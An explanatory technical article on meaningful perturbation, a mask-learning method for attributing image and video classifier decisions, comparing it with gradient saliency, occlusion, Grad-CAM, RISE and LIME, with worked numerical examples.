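# Meaningful perturbation: finding the image regions and video frames that drive a classifier's decision

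## Background: attribution, image classifiers and video classifiers

Meaningful perturbation is a method for finding the part of an image that a classifier's decision depends on. It alters regions of the image, for instance by blurring them, and searches for the smallest region whose alteration sharply reduces the classifier's confidence. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced the method for single photographs. *Interpreting video features* (Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, 2020) extended it to video, where the search runs over frames. Both papers study attribution, which means assigning responsibility for a model's output to parts of its input.

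### What an image classifier computes

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, one for red, one for green and one for blue. An image classifier is a function that turns all those numbers into one number for every class on a fixed list. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the kind of classifier on which researchers developed most of the methods below, the convolutional network. Each of its layers slides a set of small learned filters across the output of the previous layer and sets negative responses to zero; some layers then keep only the largest response in each neighbourhood. The grid of responses that one filter produces is a feature map. The last layers combine the feature maps into a raw score S for each class, and a function named softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

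P(c) = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + … ]

"Class score" here means this probability unless otherwise noted. A change to an image can raise a class's probability just by removing evidence for another class. Suppose three classes have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second raw score falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.79, although its raw score has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred raw scores when they synthesised images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They also used raw scores in their attribution maps.

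The gradient of a class score with respect to the image has one entry per input number. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward pass. Training also uses backpropagation, but to compute derivatives with respect to the network's weights, which stay fixed during attribution.

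A correct label does not show which parts of the input the classifier used. Zeiler and Fergus ask whether a classifier has located the object or is relying on its surroundings. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier answers "car" because of the road, a faithful attribution has to mark the road, even though a check against a box drawn round the car would count that as a mistake. An attribution is a claim about the classifier, so agreement with human judgement is weak evidence for it. Fong and Vedaldi concentrate on what a function does rather than how it works internally, so in principle their explanations apply to any black box.

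### Gradient saliency

The attribution map that takes the least computation is the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues run the image through the network, compute the derivative of one class's raw score with respect to every input value, and take the absolute values. For a colour image, they keep the largest of the three values at each pixel. This produces a saliency map the size of the image with a single backward pass.

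To justify using the gradient, Simonyan and colleagues start with a classifier that is linear everywhere, where the size of each weight seems an obvious measure of a pixel's importance. They then argue that other classifiers' scores are almost linear near a given image x₀, with S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at x₀. Large entries of w therefore mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most.

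Fong and Vedaldi take the same linear classifier and turn it against the method. Write it out as

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and the derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, whatever the image. Take two pixels with weights 3 and 1, and b = 0. An image with pixel values (0, 1) scores 1, all of it from the second pixel. An image with values (1, 0) scores 3, all of it from the first. The gradient is (3, 1) in both cases, so the saliency map ranks the first pixel highest even for the image in which that pixel contributes nothing. The map describes the classifier and carries no information about the particular picture.

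They argue that the gradient gives the wrong answer because it measures the effect of arbitrary small changes to the input, while the question was what happens when part of this image is removed. So they multiply each pixel by a mask value mᵢ, with 1 for kept and 0 for removed, and differentiate with respect to the mask at the point where every value is 1. For the linear classifier this gives wᵢxᵢ, which is (0, 1) for the first image and (3, 0) for the second, correct in both cases. This method assumes that black means nothing is there, because multiplying a pixel by zero turns it black. A black pixel therefore gets no credit whatever its weight, even when it is part of the object to be recognised, such as a black cat.

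It is less clear how far the objection applies beyond linear classifiers, because the gradient of a deep network varies from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi claim only that the problem is less severe in deep networks, and suggest that it can explain why saliency maps are diffuse, with strong responses in places that hold no obvious evidence. That is plausible, though they do not isolate it as the cause. A derivative also describes the effect of a tiny change, while deleting a region is a large change. The derivative of a softmax probability P with respect to its own raw score is P(1 − P), which is about 0.01 at P = 0.99. The gradient of the probability can therefore be close to zero in a region that is essential to a confident classification.

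### Occlusion and class activation maps

Occlusion makes a large change to the image and measures the effect. Zeiler and Fergus cover part of the image with a grey square, record the probability of the correct class, and repeat this with the square in different positions to map how the probability depends on its position. The map is easy to understand because each value is the result of an edit that a person can look at. But the method is slow. With a square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time, the setting that Petsiuk and colleagues use for comparison, an image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 441 runs of the network if the square stays inside the frame. The experimenter also has to choose the size and shape of the patch beforehand. Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. In a photograph of two dogs, covering either dog may leave the probability of "dog"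 unchanged, so neither seems to matter.

Class activation maps are computed from a network's internal feature maps. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses a network that averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and computes the raw class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Applying the same weights to the feature maps before averaging gives a map of where the score came from. Networks that end differently must be rebuilt and retrained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removes this restriction. It differentiates the raw class score with respect to each feature map of a late convolutional layer and averages the derivatives over all positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The method needs only one forward pass and part of a backward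 pass.

Grad-CAM loses detail. In the VGG network, a standard image classifier of the time, the last convolutional maps measure 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of about 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The method also requires access to an intermediate layer. Fong and Vedaldi mainly object that the maps this family of methods produces are heuristic, meaning that a high value at some spot does not predict how the score will change if that spot is removed. Learned masks edit the image explicitly, as occlusion does, but use gradients to search for the region, so they account for the joint effect of removing several places.

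### How video networks handle time

A video classifier receives each clip as a fixed-size block of numbers. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, write its dimensions as channels × frames × height × width. Their training clips measure 3 × 16 × 112 × 112, or about 600,000 numbers. Their 16 frames are consecutive, but frames can also be sampled from a longer recording. Mänttäri and colleagues spread 16 or 32 frames over each whole video, and their videos last from one second to almost ten. With 16 frames, neighbouring frames are therefore about 0.06 to 0.6 seconds apart. The network receives nothing from between the sampled frames, so no attribution method can assign responsibility to what happened there.

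A two-dimensional convolution that takes in several frames at once merges them into a single flat map with no time axis. A 3D convolutional network avoids this with filters that also extend over time. Tran and colleagues settled on 3 × 3 × 3 filters, which combine a small patch in three neighbouring frames and slide along the time axis as well as across the picture. The output therefore still has a time axis, and stacked layers cover longer stretches of video. Time works like a third spatial axis, so a value computed for frame 8 depends on frame 9 as readily as on frame 7. The network can still distinguish forward from reversed motion. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 on three successive frames responds with +1 to a pixel that brightens from 0 to 1, and with −1 to the same frames in reverse.

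The convolutional LSTM ("long short-term memory") works through the clip one frame at a time. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, designed it to forecast rainfall from radar images. It carries two grids from frame to frame, a memory C and a hidden state H, and updates them when frame Xₜ arrives:

Cₜ = fₜ ∘ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ tanh(Wₓ ∗ Xₜ + Wₕ ∗ Hₜ₋₁ + b)

Hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(Cₜ)

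Here ∗ is convolution and ∘ is cell-by-cell multiplication. The gates f, i and o are grids of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the new frame and its previous state. Gate f controls how much of the old memory is kept, i controls how much new content is added, and o controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. Because the updates use convolutions, each cell's state depends on its neighbours' past states. Shi and colleagues expect wider filters to capture faster motion.

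Information in this design flows only forward in time, so an edit to frame 10 cannot change what the network computed for frames 1 to 9. In a 3D convolutional network, the same edit can affect what the network computes for both earlier and later frames. Mänttäri and colleagues chose these two architectures for their video study because of this difference. Neither is a leading design any longer. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compares four current video encoders, all at the scale of a large vision transformer, a network that cuts its input into patches and relates them to one another.

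### Appearance, motion and order

A video classifier may use any mixture of appearance, motion and order. Appearance is what a single frame shows. A trumpet at someone's lips is nearly enough to identify "playing trumpet", and Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Only Time Can Tell* that many classes in video datasets can be guessed from one frame. Motion is the change from each frame to the next. It can be informative with almost no appearance, as in the psychologist Gunnar Johansson's films of lights fixed to a person's joints, which look like scattered dots until they move. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (2022) describes a dataset built on the same principle, in which no single frame reveals the action. Order is which state came first. A clip of somebody moving a cup from left to right shows the opposite action when played backwards, though the frames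 and the amount of movement are the same.

Some video classifiers cannot use frame order because of how they are built. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017) contrasts a network that compares frames in sequence with one that computes features for each frame separately and averages them. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the second network gives the same output for a clip and any shuffled version of it.

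For other networks, researchers try to remove one kind of evidence and keep the rest, which is difficult. Cutting a video down to a single frame removes motion and order, but also everything visible only in the other frames. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues therefore shuffle the frames, which preserves every picture. But viewers then connect neighbouring frames into movements that never happened. The researchers suppressed this effect in their human subjects by showing successive frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen. A network receives shuffled clips without this safeguard and has to process jumps unlike anything in ordinary footage. Shuffling can also leave some real motion. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that frames drawn at irregular intervals can still show a horse advancing steadily from left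 to right, and that a random order sometimes contains such runs.

Reversal is more selective because it keeps the frames and the paths along which things move, and changes only the direction. These edits remain standard, and Alrasheed and colleagues apply shuffling, reversal and static replacement to their encoders. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, argues that a drop in accuracy under shuffling proves that some temporal signal is in use but does not identify which source of temporal information supplies it.

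### Insertion and deletion scores

Attribution methods give conflicting results, and there is no list of correct answers to check them against. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that require only the classifier and a ranking of the pixels by importance. To compute the deletion score, one removes the pixels in steps, most important first, records the class score after each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A good ranking makes the class score fall early, so a lower area is better. To compute the insertion score, one starts from an image without usable detail, restores the original pixels in the same order, and again takes the area under the curve, but here a higher area is better. Both scores can also be computed for a video clip by removing or restoring frames or blocks of pixels.

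The table shows an invented example in which an image has five equal parts. The class score is 0.90 for the full image and zero when every part is blank. The "good" ranking puts the most important part first, and the "opposite" ranking reverses it.

| Share of image removed or restored | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, good ranking | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
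| Deletion, opposite ranking | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Insertion, good ranking | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Insertion, opposite ranking | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

Each area is the step width times the sum of the readings, with the first and last readings halved. For the top row that is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.00) = 0.26. The areas match in pairs because the example uses the same blank filling throughout, so deleting in one order produces the same images as inserting in the other.

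Real evaluations lack this symmetry. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image because a sharp-edged patch on a plain canvas can itself look like an object, as an oval patch might look like a balloon. For deletion, they fill with a constant value because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. This fill creates the sharp edges they avoid in insertion, so a low deletion score may partly reflect how strange the altered images are. The areas under the curves also depend on where the curves start. An image that starts at 0.50 tends to get a lower deletion score than one that starts at 0.90, whatever the quality of the ranking. Comparisons between methods therefore need the same classifier, images, fill and step size. Even then, the insertion score tends to favour maps that spread importance widely, as *Making Sense of Dependence*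 (2022) observes.

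## How a mask is learned for a single image

### An explanation as a prediction

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a black box will respond to certain inputs. They start with a classifier that outputs +1 for pictures of robins and −1 for everything else. The rule "the output is +1 exactly when the picture shows a robin" explains this classifier, and we can test it by running the classifier on a set of pictures. If the rule is wrong for 3 pictures in 100, its error is 0.03, which is also the classifier's error rate. The rule is therefore informative only to someone who doesn't know what the classifier is for.

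Other rules compare two outputs. "Rotating a picture does not change the answer" is a claim about pairs of pictures, and its error is the share of rotated pairs for which the answers differ. Fong and Vedaldi also consider a version limited to rotations of up to θ degrees. With θ = 0 the rule is true of every classifier and therefore useless, while a larger angle makes a stronger claim. Since an accurate rule can still be a poor explanation, they look for the rule Q with the lowest value of

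λ·R(Q) + average error of Q over the sample inputs

Here R(Q) is a penalty on rules that are complicated or uninformative, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training a classifier usually means solving a problem of the same form, so learning algorithms can search for explanations too.

For attribution, the rule is that removing a particular region from one photograph, x₀, makes the class score collapse in the altered versions. The rule is useless if the region is the whole image. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020) gives this as the reason for preferring the smallest mask that works.

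Such a rule can be tested by editing the image. In an example from Fong and Vedaldi, a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9973 for "flute", and blurring the region that the method selects lowers this to 0.0007. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) still credits the method with making explanations explicitly testable in this way. But repeating the same edit is a weak test, because the search selected that region for its effect on the score. A claim about the region should also hold for edits that the search never tried, such as filling the region differently or slightly changing its outline.

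### Three ways to delete part of an image

A photograph cannot have a hole in it. Every pixel needs some value, so deleting a region means replacing it. Fong and Vedaldi would like to imitate changes that could occur naturally in a picture, and they use three simple substitutes: a constant colour, random noise and blur. As before, the mask value m(u) of a pixel u runs from 1 for kept to 0 for fully altered. The altered image Φ(x₀; m) has these values at pixel u:

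Constant colour: m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ₀

Noise: m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u)

Blur: Σᵥ g(v − u)·x₀(v), where g is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀·(1 − m(u))

Here μ₀ is an average colour, and η(u) is Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200, the average is 120 and the mask value is 0.25, the constant-colour operator gives 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. The blur operator replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using Gaussian weights that are largest for the nearest pixels v. At m(u) = 1 this Gaussian has no width, so the pixel keeps its own value. At m(u) = 0 its standard deviation is σ₀, which Fong and Vedaldi set to 10 pixels.

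The blur formula in the 2017 paper has σ₀·m(u) instead of σ₀·(1 − m(u)), so a mask value of 1 blurs a pixel the most, whereas in the other two formulas it leaves the pixel unchanged. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses the consistent form. However, Fong describes the 2017 masks as using 1 for a fully altered pixel. Anyone who reuses a published mask or program has to check whether 0 or 1 means deletion.

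The blur operator removes detail and leaves coarse colour. A Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern by exp(−2π²σ²/p²), where σ is the standard deviation of the blur and p is the distance over which the pattern repeats, both in pixels. With σ = 10, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1 per cent of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82 per cent. A classifier that relies on overall colour may therefore hardly react to blurring. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a similar limit of their own method, LIME, which hides patches of an image. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label. A blur mask would also fail to explain it, because a blurred sepia photograph is still sepia.

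Programs may also treat intermediate mask values differently. *pytorch explain black box*, an implementation listed on ecosyste.ms, mixes the sharp image with a blurred copy, whereas the formula above varies the width of the blur. With the same maximum blur, the two methods give the same image when the mask value is 0 or 1. At 0.5, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 29 per cent of their contrast under the formula and about 50 per cent in the mixture.

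### The deletion and preservation objectives

In the deletion game, the search looks for the mask with the lowest value of

λ·‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

In the first term, ‖1 − m‖₁ is the sum of 1 − m(u) over all mask values. This is the deleted area, with a half-deleted pixel counting as half. The second term is the score of class c for the altered image. The factor λ weights the deleted area against this score, so deleting another pixel reduces the sum of the two terms only if it lowers the score by more than λ.

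Ideally, a mask would mark each pixel as kept or deleted, and the penalty would be the number of deleted pixels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the continuous mask and the sum replace these. Fong and Vedaldi learn a mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarge it to the image's size. Even this small grid has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible on-off patterns. A continuous mask makes the search feasible because derivatives can guide which values to change.

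The default penalty is λ = 0.0001 per deleted cell, so deleting all 784 cells adds 0.078 to the objective. Counting only this penalty and the classifier's score, deleting 100 cells, about 13 per cent of the image, lowers the objective if the score falls by more than 0.01. The full objective also penalises ragged masks and averages the score over small random shifts of the image, to keep the search from exploiting artefacts.

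The preservation game looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. It minimises

λ·‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Now the penalty applies to the area kept, and the minus sign rewards a high score. The two games can give different answers for the same classifier. In the photograph of two dogs described above, where either dog is enough for the answer "dog", a deletion mask has to cover both dogs, while a preservation mask needs to keep only one. If a classifier needs both a violin and a bow to answer "violinist", a deletion mask needs to cover only one of them, while a preservation mask has to keep both.

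Fong and Vedaldi mostly use deletion. In the *Supplementary Materials*, they compare deletion and preservation masks and judge by eye that deletion gives better maps. They reason that an image always contains some evidence for the class that the search can delete. If the original image already has a low score, it may be difficult to raise the score by keeping selected parts without creating artefacts. They also saw numerical instability in a few preservation masks. This explanation is reasonable for some examples, though they did not measure the difference.

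### How the price of area changes the answer

The value of λ affects which regions the mask deletes, as well as how neat the mask is. In an invented example, an image has two regions, A and B. The class score is 0.90 with nothing deleted, 0.30 without A, 0.80 without B and 0.05 without both. The table adds a penalty to the score for each deleted region.

| Deleted | Class score | Total at 0.1 per region | Total at 0.3 per region |
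|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per deleted region, the best choice is to delete both regions, for a total of 0.25. With a penalty of 0.3, it is to delete only A, for a total of 0.60. The best choice switches between these at 0.25, because deleting B after A lowers the score by that amount. Above 0.60, the best choice is to delete nothing. The classifier and the image are the same throughout, so which regions count as important depends partly on the penalty the experimenter chooses.

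The preservation game has different thresholds. Keeping A alone gives a score of 0.80 and keeping both A and B gives 0.90, so B is worth keeping only if the penalty per region is below 0.10. At a penalty of 0.15, the deletion game selects both regions, while the preservation game selects only A.

A region left out of the mask may still affect the score. With a penalty of 0.3 for including a region, B is left out even though removing it lowers the score by 0.10 if A is present and by 0.25 if A is gone. B's absence from the mask shows only that removing it didn't lower the score enough to outweigh the penalty.

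This is also Fong and colleagues' main criticism of the 2017 objective, which adds up a model response, an area and a measure of smoothness, although these have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. For example, when Fong and Vedaldi learned masks for internal layers of the VGG-16 network, they used λ = 0.00005 for a layer of 112 by 112 cells and λ = 0.01 for one of 7 by 7. The size penalty for deleting everything is then 0.63 for the first layer and 0.49 for the second, compared with 0.078 for the default image mask. Fong and colleagues later removed the size penalty by fixing the area of the mask in advance.

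### One step of the search

The search improves the mask step by step. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Perturb: enlarge the current mask and apply it to the image.
2. Score: run the classifier on the altered image, read off the probability of class c and add the cost of the deleted area.
3. Differentiate: use backpropagation to find how the total would change if each mask value rose slightly.
4. Update: move every mask value a small distance in the direction that lowers the total, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

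Only the mask changes. For the constant-colour operator with one mask value per pixel, the derivative of the total is

−λ + G(u)·(x₀(u) − μ₀)

where G(u) is the gradient of the class score at pixel u of the altered image. For a colour image, the product is summed over the three colours. The mask value falls, which means more deletion, when the product is greater than λ. Before anything has been deleted, and with black as the constant colour, the product is the gradient times the pixel value, as in the linear example above.

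Unlike a method that uses a single gradient, the search computes a new gradient after each edit. In the two-region example, let a and b be the mask values of regions A and B, set the penalty for deleting a region at 0.2, and assume that the score changes in proportion to each mask value when the other stays fixed. At the start, the derivative of the score with respect to a is 0.60, well above the penalty, so A begins to fade. The derivative with respect to b is only 0.10, so B stays. But the derivative for b is 0.25 − 0.15a, which rises as A fades. When a falls below one third, this derivative passes 0.2 and B begins to fade too. The search ends with both regions deleted and a total of 0.45 for the score plus penalties, against 0.50 for deleting A alone. With only the gradient at the original image, the search would have left B in place.

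Fong and Vedaldi describe learning the mask as extracting information from the classifier progressively, over several gradient evaluations. By default they run 300 iterations of Adam at a learning rate of 0.1. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value. Their classifier is GoogLeNet, a convolutional network.

### Where the search starts

Gradient descent only moves downhill from its starting point, and this can leave it stuck, as with the photograph of two dogs. Suppose the score is 0.90 if at least one dog is visible and 0.05 if neither is, and that it again changes in proportion to each mask value. If the search starts from the intact image, fading one dog doesn't change the score while the other is still visible. Both derivatives of the score are therefore zero, and the penalty on deleted area keeps every mask value at 1. If the search starts with both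 dogs deleted, restoring either one would raise the score by 0.85, so the dogs stay deleted as long as the area penalty per dog is less than 0.85.

The blur formula adds another obstacle. Where the mask value is 1, the blur has zero width, and widening it slightly barely changes the picture. The derivative of the score with respect to the mask is therefore zero everywhere for any intact image. Mixing the sharp image with a blurred copy avoids this problem.

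Fong and Vedaldi tried starting with random mask values and with every value set to 0, 0.5 or 1. They got the best results with a mask that already covered roughly enough of the object to suppress the score. To find one automatically, they place a circle at the centre of the image and increase its radius from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5. They take the smallest circle that produces at least 99 per cent of the drop in score caused by blurring the whole image. If no circle does, the search starts from a fully blurred image. They soften the edge of the circle so that it does not cause artefacts. For the preservation game, they use the smallest circle that preserves at least 99 per cent of the score on the same scale.

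This choice favours photographs with the object in the middle. If the evidence is near a corner, the starting circle has to be large, and the search must then restore everything that did not need to be deleted. The search is not guaranteed to find the smallest mask, and Fong and Vedaldi report that it rarely fails to converge. In one photograph labelled "holster", where even a person would struggle to see the holster, numerical instability affected the masks for several networks. They suggest that such failures may indicate a poor-quality image, but they base this on very few cases.

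### Why a method for black boxes needs gradients

Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic. Unlike class activation maps and Grad-CAM, it does not use a network's internal feature maps. They apply the same procedure to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and the masks generally mark the same or similar parts of an image. The GoogLeNet masks look slightly better, probably because Fong and Vedaldi tuned the settings on that network.

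The third part of each iteration still requires the derivative of the class score with respect to the input. Someone who can only send pictures to a remote service and read the returned probabilities cannot backpropagate through the classifier to compute it. For some models, even full access is not enough. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, so its output changes in jumps and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), a survey, accordingly places learned masks among the methods specific to deep neural networks. This restriction comes from how Fong and Vedaldi minimise the objective. The objective itself refers only to inputs and outputs, so it makes sense for any classifier that returns a score.

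One can estimate the derivatives from outputs alone by changing one mask cell at a time, but a mask of 784 cells would need 785 runs of the classifier per iteration, or 235,500 over 300 iterations. Backpropagation computes all 784 derivatives in one forward and one backward pass.

RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, uses random masks instead of searching for one. It samples on-off patterns on a coarse grid, typically 8 by 8, enlarges them to the size of the image and runs the classifier on each masked image. The attribution map is the average of the masks, weighted by their class scores. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control when comparing attribution methods across networks, because RISE needs neither gradients nor internal activations.

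### Comparison with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues also designed LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") to work without gradients. A separate algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then greys out random selections of patches and records the class probability each time. It fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, giving more weight to altered images that are close to the original. The model's coefficients are the explanation.

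*GLIME* (2023) writes each altered image as x ⊙ z + r ⊙ (1 − z), where z is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one, r is the replacement colour and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. This is the constant-colour operator with a mask that has one on-off value per patch. The main difference between the methods is that LIME summarises the scores of many random edits, while a learned mask is found by searching for one edit with a large effect.

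If all four combinations in the two-region example count equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.675 for A and 0.175 for B. B gets a value without the experimenter choosing an area penalty. However, LIME normally limits the number of patches in an explanation, and a limit of one would leave only A. The linear model also treats the effect of B as constant, although B matters more once A is deleted. A learned mask can account for this interaction because the search computes its gradients with A already deleted.

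LIME's results also depend on the patches. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that the number of patches varies with the image and the segmentation algorithm, and the linear model can only assign importance to whole patches. Making the patches smaller creates a sampling problem. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that most random samples hide about half of the patches. With 50 patches and an even chance of hiding each one, more than 95 per cent of the samples hide between 18 and 32, so hardly any resemble the original image, whose prediction LIME is supposed to explain.

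Fong and Vedaldi report that LIME takes much longer to converge than their method, with 5,000 samples against 300 iterations, and produces a coarser map. The ratio of about 17 to 1 exaggerates the difference in computation, because each iteration needs a backward pass as well as a forward one, for 600 passes in total. LIME's samples can also run in parallel, while each step of the mask search depends on the one before it. Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 samples for explaining a random forest, which took under 3 seconds on a laptop. They report around 10 minutes per prediction for Inception, an image network.

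Learning a mask takes hundreds of forward and backward passes for every image. The 2018 survey describes how to avoid this by training a second network to predict each image's mask in one forward pass.

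## How the search is kept from exploiting artefacts

An adversarial example is an image with small, often invisible changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual method follows the classifier's gradient to find pixel changes that lower the score of the correct class. The deletion game also follows the gradient to lower this score, and Fong and Vedaldi call the two procedures complementary. A mask controls where and how strongly the replacement appears, though it cannot set the new pixel values freely. With one mask value per pixel, a 224 by 224 image gives the search 50,176 values to adjust, enough to draw patterns in the replacement colour.

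Fong and Vedaldi show two searches that exploited artefacts. The first, on a photograph of a cup, had to lower the scores of the top five classes under flat colour, noise and blur together. It produced a mask with structured swirls along the rim, and GoogLeNet no longer classified the image correctly. The second search used flat colour alone, and its mask added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Someone who took this mask for an attribution would conclude that the classifier relied on the sky. Fong and Vedaldi treat it as an artefact because they want to describe how the classifier behaves under normal conditions, where such images have a negligible chance of appearing.

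The deletion game may be especially prone to artefacts. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, point out that with 1,000 classes there are many ways to lower the probability of one, since raising any of the other 999 will do. Raising the probability of one particular class by accident is harder. They saw more artefacts in deletion masks than in preservation masks, especially when the removed region was filled with a flat colour, and used preservation for the rest of their experiments. Fong and Vedaldi had chosen deletion, and both groups based their choice on looking at examples.

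### The regularised objective

To steer the search away from such patterns, Fong and Vedaldi minimise

λ₁·‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂·Σᵤ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + average over τ of f_c(Φ(x₀ shifted by τ; M))

Here m is the 28 by 28 mask, where a value of 1 means the cell is kept, and M is m after enlargement and smoothing. The first term is the area penalty described above. The second is the total variation penalty, where ∇m(u) stands for the differences between cell u and its neighbours. The third is the class score, averaged over small random shifts τ.

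With β = 3, the total variation penalty adds up the cubes of the differences between neighbouring cells. A mask of 28 by 28 cells has 1,512 neighbouring pairs. If the cells alternate between 0 and 1 like a chessboard, every pair adds 1 to the sum, and at a weight of 0.01 the penalty is about 15. The class score can fall by at most 1, which is too little to offset this penalty. A deleted square of 10 by 10 cells has only 40 pairs along its border, so its penalty is 0.40. If its edge fades over four steps of 0.25, the penalty drops to roughly 0.025, because 0.25 cubed is about 0.016. With this exponent, the penalty therefore favours soft edges as well as connected regions.

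Each cell of the coarse mask covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the mask cannot follow a thin line or alternate from pixel to pixel. Fong and Vedaldi then smooth the enlarged mask with a Gaussian of standard deviation 5. If cells alternate between on and off, the pattern repeats every 16 pixels, and the smoothing leaves roughly 15 per cent of its contrast.

Jitter makes patterns that depend on exact alignment with the image less effective. Suppose a pattern lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1 at one position but has no effect at three others that are equally likely. The average score is then 0.7. If deleting the object gives 0.1 at all four positions, the average is 0.1. The search looks for a low average, so deletion is the better solution.

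The published default settings are as follows.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.1, 300 iterations |
| Area weight λ₁ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Smoothness weight λ₂ and exponent β | 10⁻² and 3 |
| Mask | 28 × 28 cells, enlarged 8 times |
| Smoothing of the enlarged mask | Gaussian, standard deviation 5 |
| Jitter τ | a random whole number from 0 up to but not including 4 |
| Perturbation operator | blur, maximum standard deviation 10 |
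| Starting mask | smallest centred circle that gives 99 per cent of the drop from full blur |

Starting from a smooth circle also helps to avoid artefacts, since the search does not have to build a region out of scattered cells.

Fong and Vedaldi list the same two penalty weights for the mask that marked the sky, so the smoothness penalty at that strength does not seem to be enough on its own when the replacement is a flat colour. Chang and colleagues varied mask resolution and smoothness weight separately in their own search. Coarser masks removed artefacts, most visibly with flat colour. A higher smoothness weight removed more of them but eventually erased real signal too. They settled on masks of 56 by 56 cells. Fong and Vedaldi likewise blame the area and smoothness penalties for poor masks on very small objects. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*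 (2025) still uses a smoothness penalty, based on the average squared difference between neighbouring mask values.

### The transfer test

A mask that works only through its fine detail should fail once that detail is removed. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They blurred the learned masks further and applied a threshold so that every pixel was either kept or fully altered, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They used the resulting simple shapes to alter the images with blur, flat colour or noise, and measured GoogLeNet's score relative to its scores on the original and fully blurred images. The score fell quickly as the threshold rose, with all three kinds of alteration.

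This makes it unlikely that the masks generally rely on delicate intermediate values or a peculiarity of blur, as the swirls on the cup do. It is weaker evidence that each mask marks the right region, because raising the threshold also enlarges the deleted region, and the classifier's score would fall somewhat with almost any mask. A stricter test would compare each shape with others of the same size elsewhere in the image. All three operators also produce pictures unlike the ones the classifier learned from, so they may share a fault.

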